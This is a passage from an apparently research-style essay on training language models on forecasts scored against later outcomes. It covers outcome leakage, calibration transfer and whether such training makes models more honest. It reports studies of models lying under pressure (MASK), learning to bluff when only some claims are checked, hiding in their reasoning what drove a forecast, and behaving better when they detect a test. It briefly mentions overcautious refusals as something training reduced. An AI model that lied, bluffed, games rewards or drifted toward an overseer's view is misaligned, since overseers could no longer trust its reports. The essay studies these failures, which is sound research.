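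A common alternative is to compare scores before and after the training cutoff and treat better scores on older questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this is unreliable. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could have been in the training text. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, which helps them forecast events soon after it. Zhang and Stadie prove that developers cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leakage with forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions they use.

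Their result suggests that some of the gap Li and colleagues measured may come from the models knowing the background to older questions rather than the outcomes. But the instruction in Li and colleagues' experiment also told the models not to use any background from after January 2023, so in either case the models failed to ignore what they knew.

Zhang and Stadie also estimate how much partial knowledge is worth. Suppose a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the model's honest estimate to the outcome. If the honest estimate would have had a Brier loss of b, the leak reduces the loss to (1 − w)²b, a saving of

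b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

For example, a model whose honest estimate is 40% would have a loss of 0.36 if the event happened. A leak that moves the estimate halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the loss to 0.09, which is 75% of the reduction the model would get from knowing the answer. The reduction is proportional to b, the loss without the leak, so leakage helps the model most on surprising outcomes, where training should be rewarding real foresight.

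To test the formula, the researchers continued training two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for only one of the two models. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The benefit was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest, although the formula overestimated the benefit on the hardest fifth.

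Measuring leakage in an existing model requires a point of comparison, such as a similar model that can't have been trained on the outcomes, or a reliable cutoff date at which to look for a sudden drop. Using the cutoff date, the researchers found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at December 2025, though only 60 questions fell before that date. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious under the common check, but their tests could have missed effects below roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

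Arunkumar and colleagues studied whether language models that read Federal Reserve statements and minutes can estimate current US economic growth or simply remember it. For comparison, they used models that can't know the outcomes. In one test, they gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether growth had been above 2%. They scored the answers by the probability that a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. Models whose training text ended too early to include most of the answers scored as high as 0.64, apparently from general impressions of different periods. Modern models scored 0.66 to 0.83, and six of the seven clearly beat a series of small models that had read nothing later than the year before each quarter's figures came out.

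This memory didn't detectably improve growth estimates made from the documents. The largest improvement was 3.4%, but the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 to 13%. So the experiment shows that modern models have memorized which years were good, but it can't show whether that memory affected their estimates from the documents.

### Defences and their costs

No single defence closes every route.

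| Defence | What it keeps out | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen news archive | Later edits to pages | Hindsight in the search ranking | Fewer sources |
| One-month gap before resolution | Early reports of the outcome | Outcomes that were public more than a month before the recorded date | No fresh news |
| Time-masked tools | Most later pages | Some leaked results, and anything in the weights | Loss of useful evidence |
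| Live questions | The outcome, by any route | Market prices | The wait |
| Models with a strict cutoff | Later events in the weights | Leaks in search results and questions | Small, weak models |

Chandak and colleagues had their forecaster search a million articles from monthly snapshots of the news, which nobody can edit afterwards, and showed it only those published at least a month before the recorded resolution date. The articles still raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models tested, so the precautions left plenty of useful evidence. But Reuters, the Associated Press and many other outlets don't allow such collections to include their articles. The one-month gap also fails when the recorded date is more than a month late, a common error in the study's data. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older search model or simple word matching to keep hindsight out of the search ranking,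 though either may find much less.

Time-masked tools let a model search the web as if it were an earlier date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter for both the short extracts in search results and the full pages a model opens, since either can reveal the outcome. In *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), the software sets the date limit, so the model can't change it. A second model then removes results that contain information from after that date. It sees neither the question nor the answer, so it can't favour evidence for the right answer.

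Four models answered 300 questions and scored 41 to 45 out of 100 without search, 56 to 61 with search and the full filter, and 72 to 73 with search and only a date limit. Part of the last increase may be legitimate, because the full filter, which kept only 40 to 43% of the results, also removes harmless material such as published schedules. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 1.37% still contained later facts. At that rate, a forecast that used eight results would include at least one leak about 10% of the time if leaks were spread evenly, though many would be irrelevant to the question. This much leakage hardly matters in testing, but in training the reward could teach a model which searches tend to find the leaks, so developers would need to repeat the check as training goes on.

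Live questions avoid all this because there is no outcome to leak, at the price of the delays described earlier.

Developers can also train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions can also mention later events, so the project restricted those by date too. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) extends the method to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The resulting models come close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, but both of those are far weaker than current leading models. A model trained this way can serve as a point of comparison for an existing commercial model, but it can't by itself show how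 much that model remembers.

Some projects choose much earlier cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on scanned historical text and mentions a related family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Even old text needs careful cleaning. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

A strict early cutoff could help with the shortage of long-range outcomes. Developers could ask a model whose training data ends in 1913 for a 20-year forecast and score it immediately, whereas with a recent cutoff they can backtest forecasts of at most a year or so. They would have to choose the questions carefully, because a model rewarded for predicting a European war in 1914 would have that knowledge when answering every later question about the following decades.

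## Testing whether forecasting training makes other answers more honest

A developer who writes clear questions, hides the outcomes from the model and scores its forecasts properly can expect to get a better forecaster. The developer needs separate tests to find out whether the model also becomes more honest about other things, and most existing tests measure something narrower than honesty. The model's forecasting skill, its calibration and its willingness to say what it believes could each carry over to other subjects without the other two.

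| What might carry over | What would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting skill | Better scores on future events from new sources | Leaked outcomes |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities closer to actual frequencies on questions that aren't forecasts | A general drop in confidence |
| Willingness to say what it believes | Answers that change less when the model has a reason to lie | Better knowledge |

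*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows programme, illustrates the difference between knowledge and honesty with an imaginary chatbot in 1543. A clergyman asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. An evasive chatbot thinks Copernicus is probably right, but says no to avoid angering the clergyman. A mistaken chatbot says no because it trusts the Pope, so its answer is honest but wrong. Training on astronomical predictions could correct the mistaken chatbot, but the evasive one already has the right belief and would have to learn to state it even to people who don't want to hear it.

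### Forecasts from new sources

Forecasting skill carries over to new questions about the future. Turtel and colleagues' model improved on Metaculus questions, which came from people who had no part in creating its training data. OpenForecaster's main test used different news outlets from its training. Chandak and colleagues found that it was also more accurate than much larger models on 86 questions from the FutureX benchmark.

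Corrections that developers apply after training can be more fragile. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested standard formulas for adjusting a model's stated probabilities on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform outside the study's main dataset. The formulas made calibration worse, but the study's own method, which uses a small language model to estimate the corrected probability, still worked.

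### Calibration on questions with known answers

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster on questions that weren't about the future. They used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The model answered without looking anything up. Training on news forecasts improved its calibration on all three tests. The researchers suggest using the better probabilities to prevent false claims, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a probability below 10%.

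This is good evidence that calibration can carry over, but a model can also improve its calibration by becoming less confident about everything. Suppose a model gets 10% of a difficult test right and reports 60% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is 50 percentage points. If training makes it report 10% every time, the error falls to zero, even though the probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

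Some of OpenForecaster's answers fit this pattern. One question was which agency drivers in Northern Ireland would apply to for a replacement licence. Both before and after training, the model named the DVLA, which covers Great Britain, instead of Northern Ireland's DVA. Its stated probability fell from 70% to 20%, which is an improvement because the answer was wrong. But on a question about who would be the Democratic nominee for mayor of New York, the model switched from the right answer, at 60%, to a wrong one, at 40%. A few examples can't show how much of the overall gain came from lower confidence.

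A measure called AUROC helps separate the two. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always says 10% scores 0.5, the same as choosing probabilities at random.

*CALIBER* (2026) used both measures on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. It trained them to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems, and their calibration also improved on GPQA and on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. On SimpleQA, *CALIBER* was better than a competing method at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, but the competing method had a lower calibration error. A developer who looked only at calibration error would have chosen the competing method.

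Since the training problems in *CALIBER* had known answers, nobody had to wait for an outcome. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a model on mathematics, with four billion parameters. They first gave it a confidence threshold t and told it to answer only if it was more confident than that. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, answering is worth

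p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 80%, a mistake costs 4 points, so a model that is 70% sure should decline to answer. In practice, the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold.

Asking for a probability and scoring it with a version of the Brier score worked much better. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of xAI's Grok-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This suggests that calibration is a skill partly separate from knowledge.

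These results weaken the case for using delayed outcomes if the only goal is better calibration. Known answers are available immediately, and calibration training on mathematics also seems to carry over to factual questions. But overseers already know those answers, so training on them does not favour a direct translator over a human simulator, whereas training on forecasts can.

A model that is well calibrated about elections and exam questions might still be overconfident about its own work. That would be dangerous if people relied on its judgment about whether a plan to control a more powerful AI would succeed. One response is to train models on far more varied forecasts, such as how a patient's illness will progress, whether a clinical trial will finish, or whether a company will do what it told investors. Developers could also ask a programming model whether its latest change will fail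 a test, a forecast about its own work that can be checked within minutes. This training would cover more of the important questions, but it wouldn't show that calibration carries over to the questions still left out.

### Transfer in the truth-seeking study

The Anthropic fellows looked for broader changes in their study. It covers seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth, including hiding confusion about a concept, repeating common wisdom, favouring what it already believes, and writing too vaguely to be proved wrong. The fellows found promising measures for six of them, but their measure of vagueness failed.

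They then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. In about half of these tests, training didn't help or made the model worse. No set-up in this comparison improved forecasting accuracy. Only two combinations helped substantially. Rewarding consistent answers to conceptual questions made the model less confused about concepts, and rewarding accurate forecasts made its forecasts more consistent. In both cases, training and testing used the same kind of question.

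The researchers also compared system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Prompts that made models more accurate at forecasting did not tend to make them more accurate at academic review (the correlation was zero). However, the best and worst prompts differed by only about 0.02 in average Brier score, which left little variation in forecasting accuracy to correlate with review accuracy. Prompts also don't change a model's weights, so this result is weaker evidence about training than the direct tests are.

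In a separate experiment with more encouraging results, researchers trained a model on event forecasts using the Brier score. This improved its calibration and its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, while training it to imitate examples made its calibration worse. Outside forecasting, the Brier-trained model also gave fewer answers that sacrificed usefulness to avoid offending people. In the study's example, a user wants to design a sport at which men and women perform equally well on average, and an overcautious chatbot may refuse to name the physical differences that the design depends on.

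This result comes closest to what delayed verification is supposed to achieve, because a reward for accurate forecasts made a model more willing to give unwelcome answers to other questions. But it depends on a language model's judgment of which answers were overcautious. After the researchers adjusted this judge using three human-labelled examples, its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6. They warn that this agreement might break down if a model were trained to score well with the judge. The Brier training didn't do that, so this problem matters less here. A more important limitation is that the model may have become better at noticing relevant facts without becoming more willing to state facts it had already noticed.

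The researchers describe the study as preliminary. They also found that gains from different kinds of training did not accumulate. Rewarding a model for mentioning the considerations that people raised about a question greatly improved its answers on other subjects and measures. The model also began to write its answers as forecasting reports with probabilities, although nothing in its training involved forecasts. But adding Brier training afterward worked poorly. Most commercial models go through several kinds of training, so a benefit found in one experiment may not survive the rest of a developer's process.

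### What forecasters leave out

Another approach is to compare a forecasting model's statements with its internal activity. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained on OpenForesight questions. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether each forecast would prove right. The probes' estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities.

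So the model contained information about its own reliability that its stated probabilities didn't fully reflect. That isn't enough to call those probabilities dishonest, because the researchers had trained the probes with labels showing which forecasts were right. The probes could have learned to use patterns that the model itself didn't use.

The researchers also removed news articles from the prompt to see which ones the forecast depended on. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to reflect it. Changes in the probes had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the reasoning. When the researchers inserted fabricated articles, the reasoning concealed their influence only 2.9% of the time.

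One would expect these gaps from a reward that scores the forecast but not the explanation. However, the model had nothing to gain by lying in these tests, so they can't show what it would do if lying were to its advantage.

### Accuracy and honesty in MASK

Each of the 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark* pairs a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a realistic situation in which lying about it would be useful. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it about the fact three times without pressure to lie and, for yes/no facts, add two indirect questions.

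The researchers tested 30 leading models from early 2025, and none was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. They list lying rates for ten of the models, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The models often seemed able to identify their own lies. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels 84% of the time.

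Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the second correlation may come from how MASK counts lies. The benchmark can only detect a lie when it has identified a belief to compare it with, and larger models more often have consistent beliefs. Even so, the results are clear evidence that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

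The MASK results are weaker evidence about delayed verification. The larger models knew more mainly because they had learned from more text, not because their developers had scored their forecasts against outcomes. A model rewarded thousands of times for reporting its best estimate might behave differently from one that just knows more. MASK also covers only false statements, so it would miss a forecaster who stays silent about a storm.

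### When rewards for correct answers teach bluffing

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it dishonest if only some of its claims are checked. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this with a model that must say whether a computer program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. Tests can never fully confirm the answer "correct", so that answer always earns the reward without a check, even when the program contains a bug and the model is bluffing.

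Let b be the reward for the bluff, r the reward for a confirmed bug and p the chance that the model's input works. An honest attempt earns pr on average, so training favours honesty when

pr/b > 1.

Suppose a bluff earns a reward of 1, a confirmed bug earns 1.2, and the model's attempts to find a bug succeed 70% of the time. The expected reward for an attempt is then 0.84, so training favours bluffing. If practice raises the success rate to 90%, the expected reward rises to 1.08 and training favours honesty. But the model gets this practice only while it still makes attempts, so it has to improve before bluffing replaces those attempts.

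To test this, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both rewards had the same initial value, but only the checker gave a larger reward when the model improved. In nine pairs of training runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker ended mostly honest, while all nine with the lottery ended in bluffing. No run above the threshold ended in bluffing. The researchers used small models on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics.

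A larger reward for the honest answer was not always better. When pr/b was 3, two code models became very good at finding bugs but also labelled about half of the correct programs as buggy. They had learned to favour one answer instead of judging each program.

The researchers also used the logic puzzles to test whether models that had learned to bluff still represented the difference between true and false statements. Before training, they fitted a probe to separate statements that followed from given facts from those that didn't. After the models had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92 to 99% of the time. The models therefore still represented the difference, even though their answers no longer reflected it. But the probe's readings had shifted, so with its original cutoff it classified most of the false cases as true, just as the models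 did. A developer who relied on such a probe to catch lies would have to keep adjusting the cutoff.

Delayed verification could create the same incentive if developers combine it with immediate approval. Suppose a model monitoring a computer network has found signs of an intruder. It can say that everything looks fine, which nobody can check, and get a reward of 0.6 from its overseer right away. Or it can predict that the intruder will return within a month, and get 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. A model that thinks the chance of a return is 50% expects more reward from the reassuring answer. Scoring a stated probability with a proper scoring rule would remove this problem for the prediction, but only if the model can't avoid the question by giving an answer that nobody will check.

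### An experiment on pressure to lie

None of these studies trained a model on real outcomes and then gave it a reason to lie. A first attempt would need few resources, because OpenForecaster, the model it was trained from (Qwen3-8B), and 1,000 of the MASK examples are all public. Researchers could use those examples to compare how often the two models lie, but they couldn't tell whether any difference came from training on outcomes or from additional training in general. To separate the two, they would need to compare several versions of one model, one left untrained and the others given equal amounts of training.

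| Version | Reward in training | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Brier score against what happened | To test the hope itself |
| Overseer | Squared distance from the forecast of an overseer who doesn't know the outcome | To see whether the source of the reward matters |
| Known answers | Brier score on mathematics and factual questions | To see whether waiting for outcomes adds anything |
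| Mixed | Outcomes for short-range forecasts, the overseer for long-range ones | To imitate how developers might train a commercial model |
| Untrained | None | To measure how much the model lied at the start |

The test questions should look as if nobody will ever check the answers, even though someone has them. They could be about unpublished replication results or a break-in that a company recorded privately. Someone outside the research team would keep the answers sealed until every version of the model had responded. The researchers could then check whether outcome training had made the model more accurate and whether pressure made it less accurate.

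To estimate what a model believes, the researchers would ask it each question several times without pressure, as MASK does, and compare the answers with its answers to related questions. They would then ask again while giving the model a reason to say something else, such as an overseer with a strong opinion who rates the reply, or an employer who wants help defending a decision. In half of the cases they would tell the model that its answer will later count towards its score, and in the other half that it won't.

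If q is the model's probability without pressure, q′ its probability under pressure and h the overseer's probability, the shift towards the overseer is

(q′ − q) / (h − q).

Suppose the model's forecast is 70% without pressure, the overseer's is 20%, and the model's forecast under pressure is 45%. The shift is 0.5 because the model moved halfway to the overseer's forecast. A shift of 0 means pressure had no effect, and 1 means the model copied the overseer. The formula works badly when the model's original forecast is close to the overseer's, so researchers should choose questions on which the two differ widely.

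An overseer's opinion may also be good evidence, and a model that changes its belief because of it isn't being dishonest. The researchers could avoid mistaking this for dishonesty by assigning the overseer's opinion at random and telling the model so. The model would then have no reason to change its belief, but agreeing could still get it a better rating. The situations would also have to be realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

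The test also needs many questions. If one version lies in 40% of cases and another in 35%, the difference on a 1,000-question test would be just over two standard errors, barely enough to rule out chance. The researchers would need to train each version several times as well. When Bottman and Oblomkov did two training runs with the same settings, only one of the models recovered its honesty.

The clearest evidence against the hope would be an outcome-trained model that is more accurate and better calibrated without pressure, but under pressure shifts towards the overseer's view as much as the untrained model does. If it kept to its own estimate when its answer seemed likely to be scored and shifted when it didn't, that would suggest it had learned to detect when accuracy is rewarded. In a favourable result, the outcome-trained model would shift less than the untrained and overseer-trained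 ones, whether or not its answer seemed likely to be scored, and under kinds of pressure that its training hadn't included. If the version trained on known answers did equally well, developers could get the same benefit without waiting for events.

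## Whether questions that resolve represent questions that never do

Researchers can score a forecaster only on questions that eventually resolve. To apply the results to questions that never resolve, they have to assume that the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. Survey researchers face the same problem when some of the people they contact don't reply, because those people may differ from the ones who do.

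### How much the missing scores could matter

Suppose a model gives probabilities for 1,000 claims and 640 of them resolve, about the share that FutureWorld managed to score on schedule. The average Brier score on those 640 is 0.15, so the losses add up to 96. The loss on each of the other 360 claims would be somewhere between 0 and 1. The average over all 1,000 therefore lies between

96/1,000 = 0.096 and (96 + 360)/1,000 = 0.456.

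The range is 0.36 wide because 36% of the claims didn't resolve. Collecting more claims wouldn't narrow it if the same share stayed unresolved.

The top of the range is unrealistic, since the model would have to be certain and wrong on every missing claim. But even an average loss of 0.43 on the missing claims would bring the average over all 1,000 to 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. A model could reach 0.43 by giving an 80% probability to claims of which only 35% are true.

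The same arithmetic applies to honesty. If a model reports what it believes on all 640 resolved claims, its overall rate of honest answers could still be anywhere from 64% to 100%.

### When reweighting helps

Developers can narrow the range by assuming that some of the unresolved claims resemble resolved ones. Suppose the 1,000 claims cover three subjects.

| Subject | Claims | Resolved | Average Brier score when resolved | Estimated loss on all claims |
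|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 540 | 480 | 0.10 | 54 |
| Court rulings | 360 | 160 | 0.30 | 108 |
| Politicians' motives | 100 | 0 | None | 0 to 100 |

The simple average of 0.15 was too favourable, because sport made up three quarters of the resolved claims but only 54% of all claims. Reweighting corrects this by counting each resolved sports claim 540/480 = 1.125 times and each resolved court claim 360/160 = 2.25 times. The overall average then lies between 0.162 and 0.262. All the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 claims about motives, none of which resolved. Their weight would be 100/0, which is undefined, so more data about sport or courts cannot replace the missing scores.

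Reweighting also assumes that, within a subject, whether a claim resolves is unrelated to how well the model forecast it. That is reasonable when claims go unresolved because a sports website was down for a day. It is riskier for court cases, since judges may postpone the complicated ones, and the model may also forecast those less accurately. Developers can make the assumption safer by comparing cases of similar length and complexity.

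Some kinds of question have no past outcomes because the event is rare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of questions about pandemics before 2020.

Selection also starts before training. Chandak and colleagues filtered their questions to get reliable labels, so a good score on them reflects performance on questions with unusually clear answers.

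### Kinds of unresolved question

Unresolved questions differ in whether there is a fact that someone could check, at least in principle.

| Kind | Example | Is there a fact to check? | A related question that can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed or unreported event | How many passengers did a bus company carry in a year for which it published no figures? | Yes, probably in the company's files | How many did it carry in other years? |
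| Very long horizon | Will a city's population be larger in 2100 than today? | Yes, but not until 2100 | Will it be larger next year? |
| Road not taken | Would a patient have recovered without a drug? | Perhaps, but nobody can observe it | Did treated patients do better in a trial? |
| Hidden cause or motive | Did a minister believe a speech? | Yes, though the evidence may be gone | Will the minister's published diaries contradict it? |
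| A model's own reasoning | Did a news article raise the model's forecast? | Yes, in the computation itself | Does the forecast fall when researchers remove the article? |
| Conceptual or moral question | Is it ever right to break a promise to a dying friend? | People disagree about whether there is one | Will most philosophers in a future survey say yes? |

A question that resolves can be a poor substitute for a related one that never does. Suppose that in a perfectly run trial, 70% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones do. A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient who took the drug and recovered asks whether that patient would have recovered anyway. The trial only narrows the probability to between 29% and 71%. It is 71% if everyone who would recover without the drug also recovers with it. It could be as low as 29% if the drug cures many people but harms others who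 would have recovered on their own. A model could forecast trial results perfectly, and there would still be no way to check its answer about this patient.

A model's reasoning is unusual because researchers can rerun the same computation with one thing changed. Sarfati and colleagues did this by removing news articles from a forecaster's prompt. The difficulty is translating billions of arithmetic steps into a claim such as "the model trusted this article".

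Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers conceptual research the most worrying case. Developers can measure whether a forecast was accurate, and even a very long-range forecast has a well-defined answer, although they can't get it in time. But people find it hard to tell whether a new way of thinking about a problem clarifies it or is only satisfying to read. If developers reward whatever people find helpful, they could train a very persuasive system that misleads people without anyone noticing. For example, it could convince them to hand over power to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat conscious ones.

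Hanson (1990) found the same divisions when proposing betting markets on scientific controversies in *Could Gambling Save Science*. Hanson expected questions about a physical property, such as the angle between two bonds in a new molecule, to resolve easily, and questions about religion, morals and consciousness to be much harder. Hanson also expected a general claim that will keep attracting new evidence to resolve more easily than a claim about what somebody ate for breakfast ten years ago. Hanson proposed letting judges declare a question too vague to judge and letting people bet on the answer conditional on there being one. This remedy fails if nobody can ever tell whether opinions will converge.

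### Reporting the truth or predicting the record

A model that scores very well on resolved questions may still have learned the wrong habit from them. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to an official having taken a bribe. Because bribery is hard to prove, it assigns only a 15% probability to a conviction. Its developers ask about the conviction because that question will resolve.

The model could have learned to be a truth-reporter, which gives its own probability for whatever the question asks, or a record-predictor, which gives the probability that "yes" will be recorded as the answer. Both answer 15% to the question about the conviction, so they get the same score.

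An overseer then asks whether the official took a bribe. A truth-reporter answers 60%, but a record-predictor still answers 15%, which may lead the overseer to leave the official in charge of public contracts. If 60% is the right probability, the expected Brier loss against what really happened is 0.24 for the truth-reporter and 0.44 for the record-predictor.

Developers can't fix this by asking about the bribe during training and using the verdict as the label. The truth-reporter would then have an expected loss of 0.33, and the record-predictor only 0.13, so training would favour the wrong habit. Developers can score an answer only against some record of what happened. Predicting that record has the same expected score as reporting the truth when the question is about the record itself, and a higher one when the question is about something the record can get wrong.

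Delayed verification may train a model to predict what the record will show instead of reporting what is true. This is the strongest reason to doubt that it will make models honest about questions that never resolve. The difference matters less where records are good. A vote count almost always matches the votes, so predicting the count is nearly the same as reporting who got more votes. The difference is large where people have a reason to hide the facts, which is also where overseers most need an honest answer.

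### Why truth-reporting might win anyway

When two habits earn the same reward in training, a model may learn the simpler one, and reporting the truth is arguably simpler than predicting the record that will settle the question. To predict the record, the model has to work out which record will be used and then answer a question about it, rather than just answering the question it was asked. When a question is carefully worded, this extra step doesn't change the answer, so training doesn't reward the model for learning it.

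Badly worded questions and faulty labels do reward the extra step, which is another reason for developers to remove them. The argument from simplicity is also open to doubt, because language models first learn to predict what people write, and people write most records. Predicting what will appear in a newspaper or a court judgment may therefore be easy for a model even before its forecasting training begins.

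Using several kinds of record to settle claims makes it less useful for a model to predict any one of them. Suppose developers settle some bribery claims by court verdicts, some by leaked bank statements and some by journalists' investigations, and the model can't tell which they will use. It thinks there is a 60% chance that a bribe was paid, but a 15% chance that a court would confirm it, 50% that bank statements would and 55% that journalists would. If developers are equally likely to use each source, the model gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 40%. That is much closer to 60% than 15% is, but it is still too low because all three sources miss some well-hidden bribes. Adding more sources with the same weakness wouldn't help.

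No experiment has yet shown which habit models learn when they are trained on forecasting, and the truth-seeking study's mixed results on transfer give some reason for caution.

### Testing on horizons and subjects left out of training

Developers can get some evidence by treating questions that do resolve as if they didn't. For example, they could train a model on forecasts of up to a month and then test it on backtests of three to nine months. If they also train it on immediate ratings of longer forecasts, as Requiem's developers did, this test could expose the same fault. They could also leave every question about courts out of training, test the model on court rulings, and then do the same with medicine, elections and other subjects. A model that stays accurate and well calibrated on each omitted subject has probably learned something general.

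But the questions in such a test all resolve, whatever their subject, and a capable model may recognise that. It could have learned to forecast carefully whenever a question looks likely to resolve, even on subjects it has never trained on. The test can therefore show that the habit is narrow, but passing it is only moderate evidence of how the model handles questions that never resolve.

### Asking older models about later discoveries

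Models trained only on data from before a historical date allow a harder test, because people at the time did not know when certain questions would be settled. An earlier essay from Forethought suggests using such models to test long-range forecasts. They could also help distinguish models that report what is true from models that predict what will be recorded.

Continental drift, one of Hanson's examples, shows how developers could distinguish a truth-reporter from a record-predictor. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915 with extensive evidence, but other scientists called it impossible. Geologists began to take it seriously only in the 1960s, and it then became the established view. Developers could ask a model whose training text ends in 1930 whether the continents have moved, and whether most geologists will believe in 1935 that they have. A truth-reporter that found Wegener's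 evidence convincing would give very different answers to the two questions. A record-predictor trained on short-term forecasts might answer "almost certainly not" to both.

One such answer proves little, because an honest model might also have found the evidence unconvincing. The developers would need many questions, and they couldn't choose only famous cases in which the experts were wrong. Those cases would make a model that sensibly trusted experts look dishonest or foolish, and one that always disagreed with them look brilliant. Hanson suggested studying a random sample of scientific claims from past centuries to find out how often opinions converge. Such a sample would also suit this test. Some of the old questions would rely on concepts that no longer make sense, and the developers should count those too, since they show how many of today's questions may never get an answer.

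Nobody has reported results from a test like this, and the models with early cutoffs are still far weaker than the leading ones.

### Investigating a random sample

A more direct solution is to choose claims at random, whatever their subject, and spend a lot of money finding out whether each is true. Hanson's 1990 proposal included a version of this, an "audit lottery" to pay for judges. Suppose people have bet $10 in total on a claim, the judge charges $5, and the rules allow the market to spend at most 10% of the stakes, or $1, on judging. The market gambles the whole $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, 10% of the stakes is now $5, which is enough to pay the judge. If it loses, all the bets become worthless and nobody judges the claim. The bettors still have a reason to be right, because the claim has a 20% chance of being judged and the winnings are five times larger if it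 is.

For an AI developer, the lottery would decide which answers to investigate after the model has given them. Return to the 360 unresolved claims and suppose that investigators pick 36 at random and settle all of them. If the average Brier loss on these is 0.30, the estimate for all 1,000 claims is

0.096 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.204.

With a typical spread of scores, thirty-six investigations would give a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, shrinking the range from 0.096–0.456 to roughly 0.17–0.23. The investigated claims are chosen to represent the others, so the estimate doesn't depend on assuming that court cases resemble sport.

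The lottery also changes the incentive, because if every claim has the same chance of being investigated, the model can't predict from a claim's subject whether accuracy will affect its reward. The developers should give no reward for answers they don't investigate. If an overseer graded those answers instead, the report that earns the most reward would move towards the overseer's opinion.

Investigators won't always reach a verdict, though, and this can distort even a random sample. In the bribe example, where the chance of a bribe is 60%, suppose investigators could prove a real bribe half of the time but could prove an official's innocence only 10% of the time. They would confirm a bribe in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of such cases and rule one out in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. The official would be guilty in 30/34, or 88%, of the cases they settle. A model rewarded only on settled cases will therefore learn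 to report 88% instead of 60%.

Hanson's later design, *News Error Markets*, makes this condition explicit. It would show readers the chance that a claim in a news story is wrong, given that someone judges it. Judges can also rule that they can't judge a claim, and people can bet on that verdict. A developer could similarly ask a model for two probabilities, one that investigators will reach a verdict and one that the claim is true if they do. This would make the distortion visible, but it wouldn't recover the 60%, because the developer can't score the model's beliefs about cases that investigators never settle.

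Investigating randomly chosen questions works best for hidden events, because investigators can hire forensic accountants and interview witnesses. Investigation can't show what would have happened to one patient without a drug or settle a moral question.

### Checking consistency

Even when no investigation can settle a question, developers can test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Researchers have developed several methods for doing this, but have validated them mainly on questions with known answers. Using these methods on questions that never resolve therefore requires the same assumption as delayed verification, that results from questions with known answers carry over.

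Paleka and colleagues used ten logical checks. In the simplest, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. Another uses the rule

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

If a model gives a 50% chance that a party wins an election and a 40% chance that the party raises taxes if it wins, it should give a 20% chance that both happen. The researchers measured violations of rules like this in two ways. The arbitrage measure is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. For example, if the model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. The frequentist measure compares the violation with the random variation expected if the model estimated probabilities by counting simulated outcomes.

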